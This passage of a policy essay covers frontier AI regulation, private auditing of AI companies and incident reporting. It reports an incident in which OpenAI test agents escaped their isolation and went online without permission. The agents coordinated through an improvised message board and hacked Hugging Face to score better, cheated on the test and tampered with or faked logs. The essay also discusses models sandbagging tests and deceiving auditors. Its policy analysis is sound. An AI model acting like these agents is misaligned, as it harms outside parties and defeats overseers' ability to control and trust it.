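The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No finding, lawsuit or fine over the model appears to have become public by December 2026. The lack of public action doesn't clear OpenAI, and other companies still don't know how the state would interpret an unclear promise. SB 53 has a good-faith exception for a company's statements but not for failing to follow its framework, so a court would have to decide what the clause meant.

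### What the critics say is missing

Critics object that the state laws prescribe no safeguards. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, says SB 53 requires companies to do little more than choose a voluntary plan and be honest about it. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) had already argued, in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, that OpenAI's plan guaranteed no particular safety practice. If that is right, a state could enforce the plan without ensuring any particular safety practice.

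Because he doubts officials, Ball replies in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* that the lack of prescription is partly a strength, since it leaves technologists to work out the best safeguards. He is persuasive on technical safeguards. OpenAI was still building its system for monitoring internal use in February, and legislators could hardly have specified a better one.

But his reply doesn't justify letting companies make vague promises. A law could require every framework to state which test result triggers which safeguard, while letting the company choose both. It could also require a standard measure of research speed. Officials wouldn't need to know how to make a model safe to enforce either rule. Without such rules, SB 53 gives companies a reason to be vague, because an attorney general can much more easily show that a company broke a precise promise than a vague one. New York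 requires companies to describe their approach "in detail", which may help a little.

The other complaint is that nobody routinely checks whether companies follow their frameworks, and Ball agrees. He declined to judge the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute because he was advising an organisation that was writing a report on SB 53. But he thought the public quarrel showed the problem, since no trusted body existed to settle it.

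The attorney general can sue, whistleblowers can come forward, and a company that redacts a published document must keep the full version for five years. These partial checks all depend on someone first suspecting that something is wrong. Early drafts of both laws required outside audits, which Ball wants to revive in a more developed form.

### The European Commission's powers

In the European Union, a regulator checks that companies comply. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A provider (the company that puts the model on the market) must notify the Commission about such a model, test it, assess and reduce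 its systemic risks, and protect it from theft. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that European disclosures go directly to regulators, whereas California requires companies to publish much of the equivalent information.

Articles 91 to 93 of the Act let the Commission go further than either state. It can require a provider to hand over documents and information. If these don't show whether the provider is complying, or if there may be a systemic risk to investigate, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also ask for access to the source code. It can then request changes that reduce the risk, or have the provider restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it.

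The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, that is €1.5 billion. The Commission can also fine a provider for refusing access, failing to answer questions or giving misleading answers.

These powers mostly concern models on the European market. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on sale. Its preamble adds that the duties should not apply to a provider's own model if its use is purely internal, is not essential to a product or service for others, and does not affect people's rights. A research model that never leaves the developer's computers in California is therefore largely outside the Act. If such a model wrote most of the code behind a product sold in Europe, the Commission might argue that this use was essential to the product, but the text is unclear on this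 point.

Once the company sells a model in Europe, it must assess systemic risks from the model's development as well as its use. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities to consider. The Commission could then reasonably ask how an unreleased system had helped to build the model on sale, although the company might have been using that system for months by that point.

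| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |
| Training threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations for the strictest duties |
| Model used only inside the company | Confidential risk summaries | Confidential risk summaries, if the model has a link to New York | Largely outside the Act |
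| Regulator's power to ask for more | No express power for the office that receives the summaries | Can write new reporting rules | Can demand information and evaluate models |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California receives some information about companies' internal models but has little power to question it, while the European Commission has that power but can seldom use it until a model is on the market. A government with both early information and the power to question it could ask a company how fast its research was going, and check the answer, before the public had heard of the model.

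### Whether the state laws will survive

Congress could give the federal government such a power, or stop the states from creating it. The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in early December 2026, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). Attempts in Congress to preempt state AI laws, meaning to override them with federal law, have so far failed. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.

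The Trump administration then tried to act without Congress. An executive order in December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some broadband funding to states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a proposed statement that laws like Colorado's AI Act have no force where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme.

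Neither step repealed SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that the president cannot abolish state laws, and his organisation makes the same argument about the FTC, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But a state may give up a law before a court rules on it. Colorado replaced its law in May while lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department were pending.

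The most relevant bill is the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Their June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The version they introduced in July would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan outlined a change that would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one, but she had not released the full text by the end of November.

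At the December debate that Keith covered, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected that "Three years is a lifetime in AI". In the timetable from Chan and colleagues, the tenfold speed-up takes about half that long, which supports his objection. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, wanted one national standard because differing state rules are expensive to follow, especially for small companies. His concern is reasonable for AI products in general but applies less to laws that mostly cover companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

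The nation's governors proposed a compromise in November. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that they want the federal government to oversee national and international risks, and the states to regulate how people use AI in areas that states already oversee. That division would leave automated AI research mainly to the federal government, so the compromise would help only if Congress passed a law at least as strong as the state laws.

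The wording of the federal bill could determine what New York's new office can do. If the office required companies to report an acceleration factor in 2027, the July version of the bill might block the requirement as a new obligation, while Trahan's revision could allow it. Her revision has better prospects in the next Congress, where Democrats will hold majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Those majorities are too small to override a presidential veto without Republican votes.

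## Private auditing of AI companies' safety promises

Ball wants private auditors to check whether AI companies follow their published safety policies, much as accounting firms check the accounts of public companies. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require such audits, starting in 2028.

### Why investors trust company accounts

In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Ball imagines a world in which Walmart must publish its income but auditors do not exist. Walmart could obey the law by reporting a number, and investors would have no way to tell whether it was true. In the real world, several institutions make the number believable:

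- The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private non-profit, writes the accounting rules.
- The SEC oversees that board.
- Private accounting firms check whether each company's accounts follow the rules.
- The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the firms that audit listed companies, and can punish those that do it badly.

Investors never see most of Walmart's records. But they know that Walmart didn't write the accounting rules, that an outside auditor checked its records against those rules, and that the auditor could lose its business for approving false accounts.

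Ball wants similar private bodies for frontier AI, which would report some findings publicly and others privately. They could also advise the government on how automated research might affect jobs, competition and national security. He wants federal agencies to oversee these bodies, and he expects them to use AI for much of the work, partly to keep audits cheap. Audits could begin before Congress acts, because an insurer could refuse to cover a developer that had not passed one.

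The analogy fits badly in one respect, because Walmart follows accounting rules that apply to every public company, whereas an AI developer writes the safety policy that its auditor would check. Ball accepts this for now and hopes the auditors will help the industry develop shared technical standards. Until those exist, an audit can show that a company follows its own policy without showing that the company is safe.

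### What an AI auditor would check

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how this could work. Its authors include Ball and several people who work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR. In February, Ball was an unpaid adviser to the institute where Brundage works and held a small stake in an AI insurance startup that employs two other authors. These people know auditing better than almost anyone, but some would gain from a law that required it.

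They want auditors to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, AI systems behaving in ways nobody intended (including loss of control), theft or tampering, and harm from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. The list doesn't include the speed of AI research, so an auditor would examine it mainly when checking a company's own promises, such as Anthropic's acceleration threshold.

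For automated research, the most useful advice from Brundage and colleagues is to audit the whole company instead of one model. A developer has many models at once, including research versions and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. An auditor who tested only the public chatbot could correctly report that it was well controlled while an unreleased model was editing the company's training code. Brundage and colleagues call this mistake "portfolio blindness". Safe parts can also combine into something unsafe, as when a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat might still cause harm once software lets it take a long series of actions with many tools.

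Auditors would therefore need three kinds of evidence:

- **Models and the software around them.** Auditors would test several versions, including some without safeguards, to learn what could happen if the safeguards failed.
- **Computing hardware.** Records of how the company divides its chips could show how much it spends on research agents. At the higher levels of scrutiny, they could also expose training runs that the company had not mentioned.
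- **Management.** Meeting notes, decision logs and staff interviews could show who chose an experiment and whether anyone understood the result.

An official would need decision logs to tell weak recursion from strong. For example, a log might show that one manager had approved 200 proposals in a row from AI agents, each within a minute.

Developers will reasonably worry about leaks, because thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest having auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored laptops, and dividing sensitive material so that no auditor sees all of it. Software can also let an auditor test a model without either side revealing its secrets. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried such software, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

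### Four levels of confidence

"Audit" can refer to either a three-week test or a permanent inspection, so Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can use | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Test access to one system, some private documents, the company's word | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems | $300,000–$600,000 |
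| 2. Moderate | Months | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems, computing records, interviews across the company | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years | Full access, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips, unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

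They recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought the third level was very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible. They guessed that, with enough investment, the third might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth late that year.

METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic fall between the first two levels. METR had the time, interviews and computing records that the second level calls for, but it could not freely use Anthropic's unreleased models. It was also measuring the speed of research rather than checking whether the company kept its promises.

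The first two levels assume that the company is not seriously trying to deceive the auditor. Automated research adds another possible source of deception, because AI systems may produce much of the evidence. A model might deliberately do badly on a test, and an agent might write a misleading log without anyone at the company knowing. Second-level auditors would look inside the model for signs that it was underperforming on purpose. Misleading logs are harder to catch, especially if auditors rely on AI to read them, as Ball expects. If auditors use the developer's own model, a flaw in that model could affect both the research and the audit.

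There is some evidence that outside testing helps even without full access. The British institute and CAISI have both found problems in unreleased models that the developers then fixed. These examples show that outsiders can catch problems a company has missed, but not that an auditor could catch something a company wants to hide, which is harder.

### What is still missing

**Standards.** According to Brundage and colleagues, nobody has yet written criteria for auditing frontier AI that are both detailed enough and widely accepted. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for instance, an auditor could have established what monitoring OpenAI had, but would still have had to decide what the company's ambiguous promise meant. The auditor might, though, have asked OpenAI to clarify the promise before the release.

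Standards written too early can let a company meet the letter of a test without becoming safer. They can also become outdated, since standards bodies often take years to revise a rule, while AI can change within months. Brundage and colleagues suggest keeping the goals of an audit fixed and letting auditors change their methods. This gives auditors more discretion, so someone has to check how they use it. Brundage and colleagues propose an equivalent of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) that would accredit AI auditors, repeat some of their work and expel those who do it badly.

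**Trained auditors.** Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full time on independent safety assessments of frontier AI. At the time, METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which specialises in testing for deception, had 15 to 20. Many other experts own shares in the companies they would be auditing. Brundage and colleagues propose training academics as auditors and barring lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit. Experts who own shares could still help with narrower tasks if they disclose their holdings.

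Ball and his co-authors prefer private auditors partly because governments struggle to hire technical staff. Their own figures weaken this argument. The British institute, a government body, had more than 100 technical staff, well over twice the combined lower estimates for Apollo and METR. Pay is still a problem for governments, but Britain has shown that a determined government can recruit. A better argument for private auditors is that they spread power. If one agency did all the audits, a government could use it to favour one company or punish another.

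**Liability.** A company could sue an auditor over a critical report that lowered its share price, and the lawsuit could bankrupt an auditor with a few dozen staff. Auditors might therefore refuse to audit the riskiest developers, which most need auditing. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. But fear of lawsuits also keeps auditors careful, and overly broad protection could mean that neither the developer nor the auditor has to pay for a disaster the audit should have prevented. Until accepted practice exists, courts would also have difficulty deciding who had followed it.

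### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Illinois's law, SB 315, largely follows those of California and New York and covers companies of the same size. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither state requires independent audits. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees a shift from trusting companies' own reports to verifying them, and compares it to the audits the European Union requires under its Digital Services Act.

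Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 1 January 2028. The auditor must check whether the company has substantially complied with the act's main safety section, including by following its own safety framework, sending the state summaries of the risks from internal use, and making no materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) treats this assessment as a second task alongside the compliance audit. For automated research, the assessment may matter more than the compliance audit, because a company can publish every required document while the person in charge of safety has no power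 to stop a training run.

The rules on access are strong. Auditors may see everything reasonably necessary, including the full versions of documents the company has published with redactions. The company can require auditors to read the material on its premises and limit their note-taking. Some limits are sensible, but an auditor who can't take notes would struggle to compare hundreds of decisions made over a year.

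To keep the auditor independent, neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The company still chooses and pays its auditor. The lead auditor must sign the report, which Brundage and colleagues say has improved results in financial auditing.

The act gives the auditor no right to publish the report. The company publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it must generally explain what kind of information it removed and why. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. The act exempts unredacted audit reports that these offices hold from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some of them. But it does not clearly entitle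 officials to demand one. The attorney general could therefore have to decide whether to sue a company without seeing the passages the company removed.

Under the bill the Illinois Senate passed, a company that skips its audit or violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The fines do not apply to careless auditors. The bill also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which do not yet exist for frontier AI and would have to be written within about a year.

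A company can still limit what the auditor checks. If Anthropic leaves its acceleration threshold out of its Illinois framework, as it does in California, the auditor might never have to check whether the company has taken the steps it promised to take after crossing the threshold.

Illinois would accept a federal law in place of its own only if that law required equivalent audits. If Congress passed the July version of the FRONTIER Act, Illinois might not have that choice, although Trahan's revision could let the state keep its law.

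### California creates a supply of auditors

In 2026, California Governor Newsom signed two bills that set rules for AI auditors but do not require frontier developers to hire one. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of "independent verification organizations" under the state's Government Operations Agency and sets requirements for their expertise, according to Senator McNerney's office. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

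An earlier, more ambitious version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write the standards for AI audits, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The commission would have set a minimum standard for obeying state law and an advanced one for companies that did substantially better, along with procedures for suspending auditors. It would have been close to the PCAOB-like body that Brundage and colleagues want.

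An early draft of the California Legislature's AB 1405 would also have let auditors disclose a client's information in response to an official inquiry from a state or federal regulator. Illinois would benefit from a similar rule, because its attorney general could then ask the auditor about a passage that the company had removed.

The Illinois and California laws could work well together. Illinois will require audits but has no body to certify auditors, while California will have a register of auditors but will not require audits. Illinois could start by recognising auditors who meet California's standards.

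### The companies' own promises

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with continuing access to staff, data and unreleased models. The news agency ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. In Hyperdimensional, Ball describes placing the evaluators in development teams, where they could watch decisions being made.

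An embedded evaluator could notice that staff had stopped reading the research agents' work months before an annual auditor, who might never find out if the records didn't show it. But an evaluator who works alongside a company's staff for years may come to share their assumptions, and one who depends on the company's goodwill can lose access after an unwelcome finding. Neither pledge gives the evaluator a legal right to stay.

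On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", covers more companies than the embedded-evaluator pledges do, but no court can enforce it.

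| | Independence | Access | Publication | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits | Company chooses and pays; neither side may have a financial interest in the other | Everything reasonably necessary | Company publishes a redacted copy | Binding from 2028 |
| California's verification system | State sets standards for auditors | Only if the company takes part | Any public report depends on the company first agreeing to an audit | Voluntary |
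| Embedded evaluators | Depends on the company's agreement with them | Continuing, including unreleased models | Depends on the same agreement | Voluntary pledges |
| White House accord | No enforceable rule | No enforceable rule | No enforceable rule | None |

None of these gives an auditor continuing access, a right to publish and legal protection at the same time. The embedded evaluators would probably see the most, but only Illinois will make it illegal for a company to turn auditors away.

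### What an audit would cost

Ball says audit fees average less than 0.10% of a public company's revenue. His evidence is thin, since he asked OpenAI's Codex to analyse SEC data and then compared its answer with some search results. But even a rough figure shows which companies could afford an audit.

The Illinois law applies to developers with revenue above $500 million. At that threshold, 0.10% of revenue is $500,000, enough for a first-level audit but only half the minimum estimate for the second level. For a developer with revenue of $50 billion, 0.10% is $50 million, far more than the estimate for the highest level. If Ball's figure were ten times too high, the larger company would still have $5 million, which might be enough.

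Cost is therefore a weak objection for the largest developers but a more serious one for new developers. Ball himself worries that expensive audits could keep new developers out of the market. A $1 million second-level audit would cost the smaller company 0.2% of its revenue, twice his ceiling. Regulators could reduce that burden by asking for less thorough audits of companies whose models are well behind the frontier.

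Only a few hundred specialists are available, so it may be hard to get a good audit quickly, even with enough money. A sudden legal requirement could lead to many hurried, shallow audits. Brundage and colleagues want someone to regularly publish the number of qualified auditors, so that legislators don't require more work than those auditors can do properly.

### How much happens between audits

At 1.9 times the old pace, METR's main estimate for Anthropic, an annual audit covers

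12 months × 1.9 = 22.8 months

of progress at the old rate, or 1.9 years. To cover only one year of old-style progress, the auditor would have to return every 12/1.9 ≈ 6.3 months.

The wait for the first audit is longer, at 14 months from METR's report in November 2026 to the start of the Illinois requirement in January 2028. At 1.9 times the old pace, those months would bring as much progress as about 27 months did before (14 × 1.9 ≈ 27). With METR's wider range of 1.1 to 2.9, the figure would be between 15 and 41 months. These estimates assume a constant pace.

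The first report could arrive much later than January 2028, because the act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. Companies' duty to follow a framework under Illinois law begins on the same day as the audit requirement, so an auditor may want to wait until there is a full year to examine. A compulsory audit report at the end of 2028 would come 26 months after METR's, enough time for about 49 months' worth of progress at the old pace.

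An annual audit still suits matters that change slowly, such as whether the safety team can overrule a product manager. Brundage and colleagues want additional reviews after events such as a major training run or a serious incident, and automatic monitoring of anything that can change daily. They also propose that an audit should expire when its assumptions stop being true. For example, an auditor might certify a company's oversight on the condition that people approve all changes to the training code. If the company later let AI agents approve some of them, the certificate would lapse until the auditor had reviewed the new arrangement. Illinois requires none of this, but a company could ask its embedded evaluators to do it.

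### Enron and the problem of who pays

Financial auditing, which Ball admires, has failed badly too. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, although its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts. Andersen was also earning large consulting fees from Enron. Congress responded the following year by passing the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created one of the system's main safeguards, the PCAOB. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that financial auditors still have conflicts of interest and sometimes follow procedures so closely that they miss the larger problem.

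An auditor has a reason to be lenient if its client can replace it. Illinois bans payment for a favourable result, but an auditor may still expect to lose next year's contract if its report is harsh.

The small number of frontier developers makes this worse. In other fields, rules often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. If an auditor's only clients were the six companies that signed the White House accord, and they paid equally, each would provide 16.7%. The auditor would need at least seven equal clients to stay below 15%, and at least eleven to stay below 10%. There may not be that many frontier developers willing to hire it, so a specialist auditor would need other work or a looser rule.

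Brundage and colleagues list several ways that someone other than the AI companies could pay the auditors, including an industry levy, a fund run by regulators, and insurers. They do not choose between them, because there is little evidence about which works best. One advantage of insurers is that they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Ball also thinks audits could begin through insurers without a new law.

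However, insurance is less promising for automated research than for AI products. An insurer can estimate how often a chatbot will give a customer bad advice, because this happens often enough to count. Insurers have no such record of AI systems corrupting the training of their successors, and the damage could exceed what they could pay. The paper predicts that insurance will work mainly for the use of AI systems, not for the deep uncertainties of developing them. A levy would fit this risk better, because it could fund auditors without anyone having to estimate the cost of a catastrophe.

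### Accounts describe the past

Financial auditors mostly check things that have already happened, such as whether Walmart received a payment last year, and they can do this using the company's records. The main worry about automated AI research is what future models will do, which auditors can't determine from records.

An auditor can still check whether a company ran the tests it promised, reported the results honestly and acted on them. In Brundage and colleagues' example of a second-level finding, the auditor repeats a company's tests and confirms that the company followed its own rules before a release. Such a finding is narrow, but the public currently has to trust companies even on these points.

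Auditors can also examine a company's plans. When METR reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it projected how capable OpenAI's models would become, drawing on private statements about what the company expected. An auditor who returned every six months could also compare old forecasts with what happened. If a developer had repeatedly underestimated its next model, the auditor could warn that its latest forecast was probably too low. Anthropic's finding that it had crossed its acceleration threshold relied on forecasts, so this check would be especially useful there.

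Experience is the hardest part of financial auditing to reproduce for AI. Thousands of companies publish audited accounts, and when one of them turns out to have no money, everyone can see that its auditor failed, and investigators can work out why. There are only a few frontier AI developers, and a clean report followed by a year without incidents could mean that the audit was good or that the company was lucky. AI auditors would have to learn mainly from smaller failures and near misses, which someone would have to report.

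## Incident reporting: the break-in at Hugging Face

The best-known failure so far took place in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a public platform for AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to attack the company, and it is still unclear whether any law required OpenAI to report the break-in.

### Who noticed, and when

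OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had turned off some of the safeguards used in its public models to see how much the tested models could do. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions. They left one another messages on an improvised board and attacked Hugging Face to try to do better on the test.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July before OpenAI had noticed the intrusion, reported that an autonomous AI system had reached some internal datasets and credentials. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its security team received an alert on 19 July, connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and announced this on 21 July. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental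 attack* (2026) adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

OpenAI had a good part of the warning it needed about six weeks before the attack. The first message from one agent to others dates from 12 May. In late May, a team at the company saw agents using a message board and going online without permission. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff made repairs, which happened to wipe the board, and the tests resumed. The leaders handling the outage could have acted on the warning, but they either did not know what the other team had seen or did not grasp what it meant.

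### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI asked two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, to investigate. They spent six days at the company's offices and published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

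The investigation changed the explanation of why the agents broke in. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI described models obsessed with finding the test's solutions. But according to Greenblatt's summary, within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test. They spent the following days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI's review found this effort was pointless, because the scoring program did not run the check the agents were trying to defeat.

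The investigators had fewer problems with secrecy than METR later had at Anthropic. Except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. However, OpenAI decided which days they could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July, while the web version of the investigators' report starts it on 26 June. Both periods leave out the warning signs in May, so the public has only OpenAI's account of why nobody acted on them.

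### Why an accident in testing matters

Automated researchers would work under similar conditions, with many agents, hard tasks, a score to improve and nobody reading most of what they write. If a thousand agents quietly agree to share their answers, someone who checks a few of them may see nothing odd. National Law Review points out that no agent alerted a researcher.

The accident also shows how a fault can spread through research. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that the training then rewarded it. A company that used such a model to help build the next one could pass the cheating on, a danger Chan and colleagues describe. The agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Research agents could do damage there more easily, because the company would already have given them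 access to some of those systems.

This break-in happened during a hacking test with the safeguards off, but OpenAI's agents had already attacked outsiders during more routine work. In May, agents filling in spreadsheets and writing reports attacked RubyGems, a free service for sharing software. In June, an agent looking up public spending on medicines broke into an Australian government website. Both incidents are described below. These tasks are much closer to a research assistant's normal work than a hacking test is, so the incidents are more relevant to ordinary research.

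### What companies have to report

Three sets of rules could apply to an accident like this one, along with the voluntary European code of practice that OpenAI has signed.

| | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A "serious incident" involving a model with systemic risk | Without undue delay | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
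| EU code of practice | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days for cybersecurity breaches, 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | The AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services, or for the 24-hour notice a suitable authority such as the police |
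| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

The code's deadlines come from TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

A company cannot report an incident it has not discovered, so even a short deadline does not guarantee prompt reporting. For example, OpenAI's agents used the wiki in TNW's headline, an abandoned German website, as a message board for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found it. OpenAI has since filed a report with the Commission, but the Commission will not say when it received the report, so outsiders cannot judge whether there was undue delay.

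None of the duties in the table requires a company to tell the victim.

### Doubts about the European duty

OpenAI told the Commission about the Hugging Face break-in before the news became public, and Anthropic did the same for separate break-ins at three companies, according to an official quoted in The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But it is unclear whether OpenAI was required to report the break-in.

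The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a research group, explains why in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. The Act's definition of a serious incident was written for finished AI products. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property could plausibly describe the attack on Hugging Face, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects. The agents copied data and took over servers but didn't damage any equipment.

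The Commission has tried to fill this gap. Its guidelines and the code of practice both count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. LawAI finds this reading persuasive, since the duty exists so that regulators learn about dangers they cannot see. But neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court. The Commission's separate draft guidance on serious incidents doesn't help, because it applies only to high-risk AI systems, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains.

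Küsters notes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Act's exemption for testing before a model goes on sale raises another doubt, because OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage. LawAI answers by pointing to a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents also took part. OpenAI had released it on 9 July, two days before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. Because the duty covers incidents that a model causes indirectly, Sol's part could trigger a report, which would then have to describe the unreleased model too.

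The argument for a duty is reasonable, but it would have been much weaker if OpenAI had released Sol a month later or if only the internal model had been involved. A company that automates its research will probably use its best unreleased models for the work, so this duty is least likely to cover accidents in research.

### Doubts about the state laws

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, meaning at least an injury. One of the three is loss of control, so under that category a company need not report losing control of a model until someone is hurt.

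The fourth category does not require an injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that the attack might count as deception and was probably outside what the test had been designed to provoke. They doubted that it demonstrated the required increase in catastrophic risk, because nobody was injured and the financial loss was limited.

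The case for a report is stronger now. Investigators have found that agents tried to tamper with logs, and LawAI adds that some successfully faked records of their own work, which is hard to call anything but deception. OpenAI has also called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, which would make it hard for the company to argue in court that the incident did not demonstrate any greater risk. Still, a company deciding within 15 days whether to report would not have had most of this evidence.

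California's SB 53 requires a company to report only the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a short description. Updates are optional, so OpenAI could have filed an honest but incomplete explanation of the agents' behaviour in July without being required to send the better one in August.

A state executive order now calls for a new definition of critical safety incidents that includes loss of control. LawAI wants companies to report events that anyone can recognise, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or attacking a computer system, whether or not they cause harm. It also wants California to cover all of a frontier developer's models, including those still in training, and to let officials demand records and testimony.

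Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the law's limited scope and sees the law's reports as a way to gather the information lawmakers need to improve it. This approach is sensible when nobody agrees on what counts as dangerous behaviour. But it works only if companies report the incidents lawmakers could learn from, and the law's current definition of an incident may leave out the most instructive one so far, the break-in at Hugging Face.

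A broad definition also has a drawback, since it could produce too many reports. OpenAI's later review covered billions of training and evaluation runs. If one run in a million broke a rule seriously enough to report (an invented rate), each billion runs would produce a thousand reports, and a state office could easily miss an important one. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies report the worst incidents immediately and group the rest in periodic reports. That would probably keep the number of reports manageable, but the company would still have to decide which incidents were the worst.

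### How long RubyGems and Australia waited

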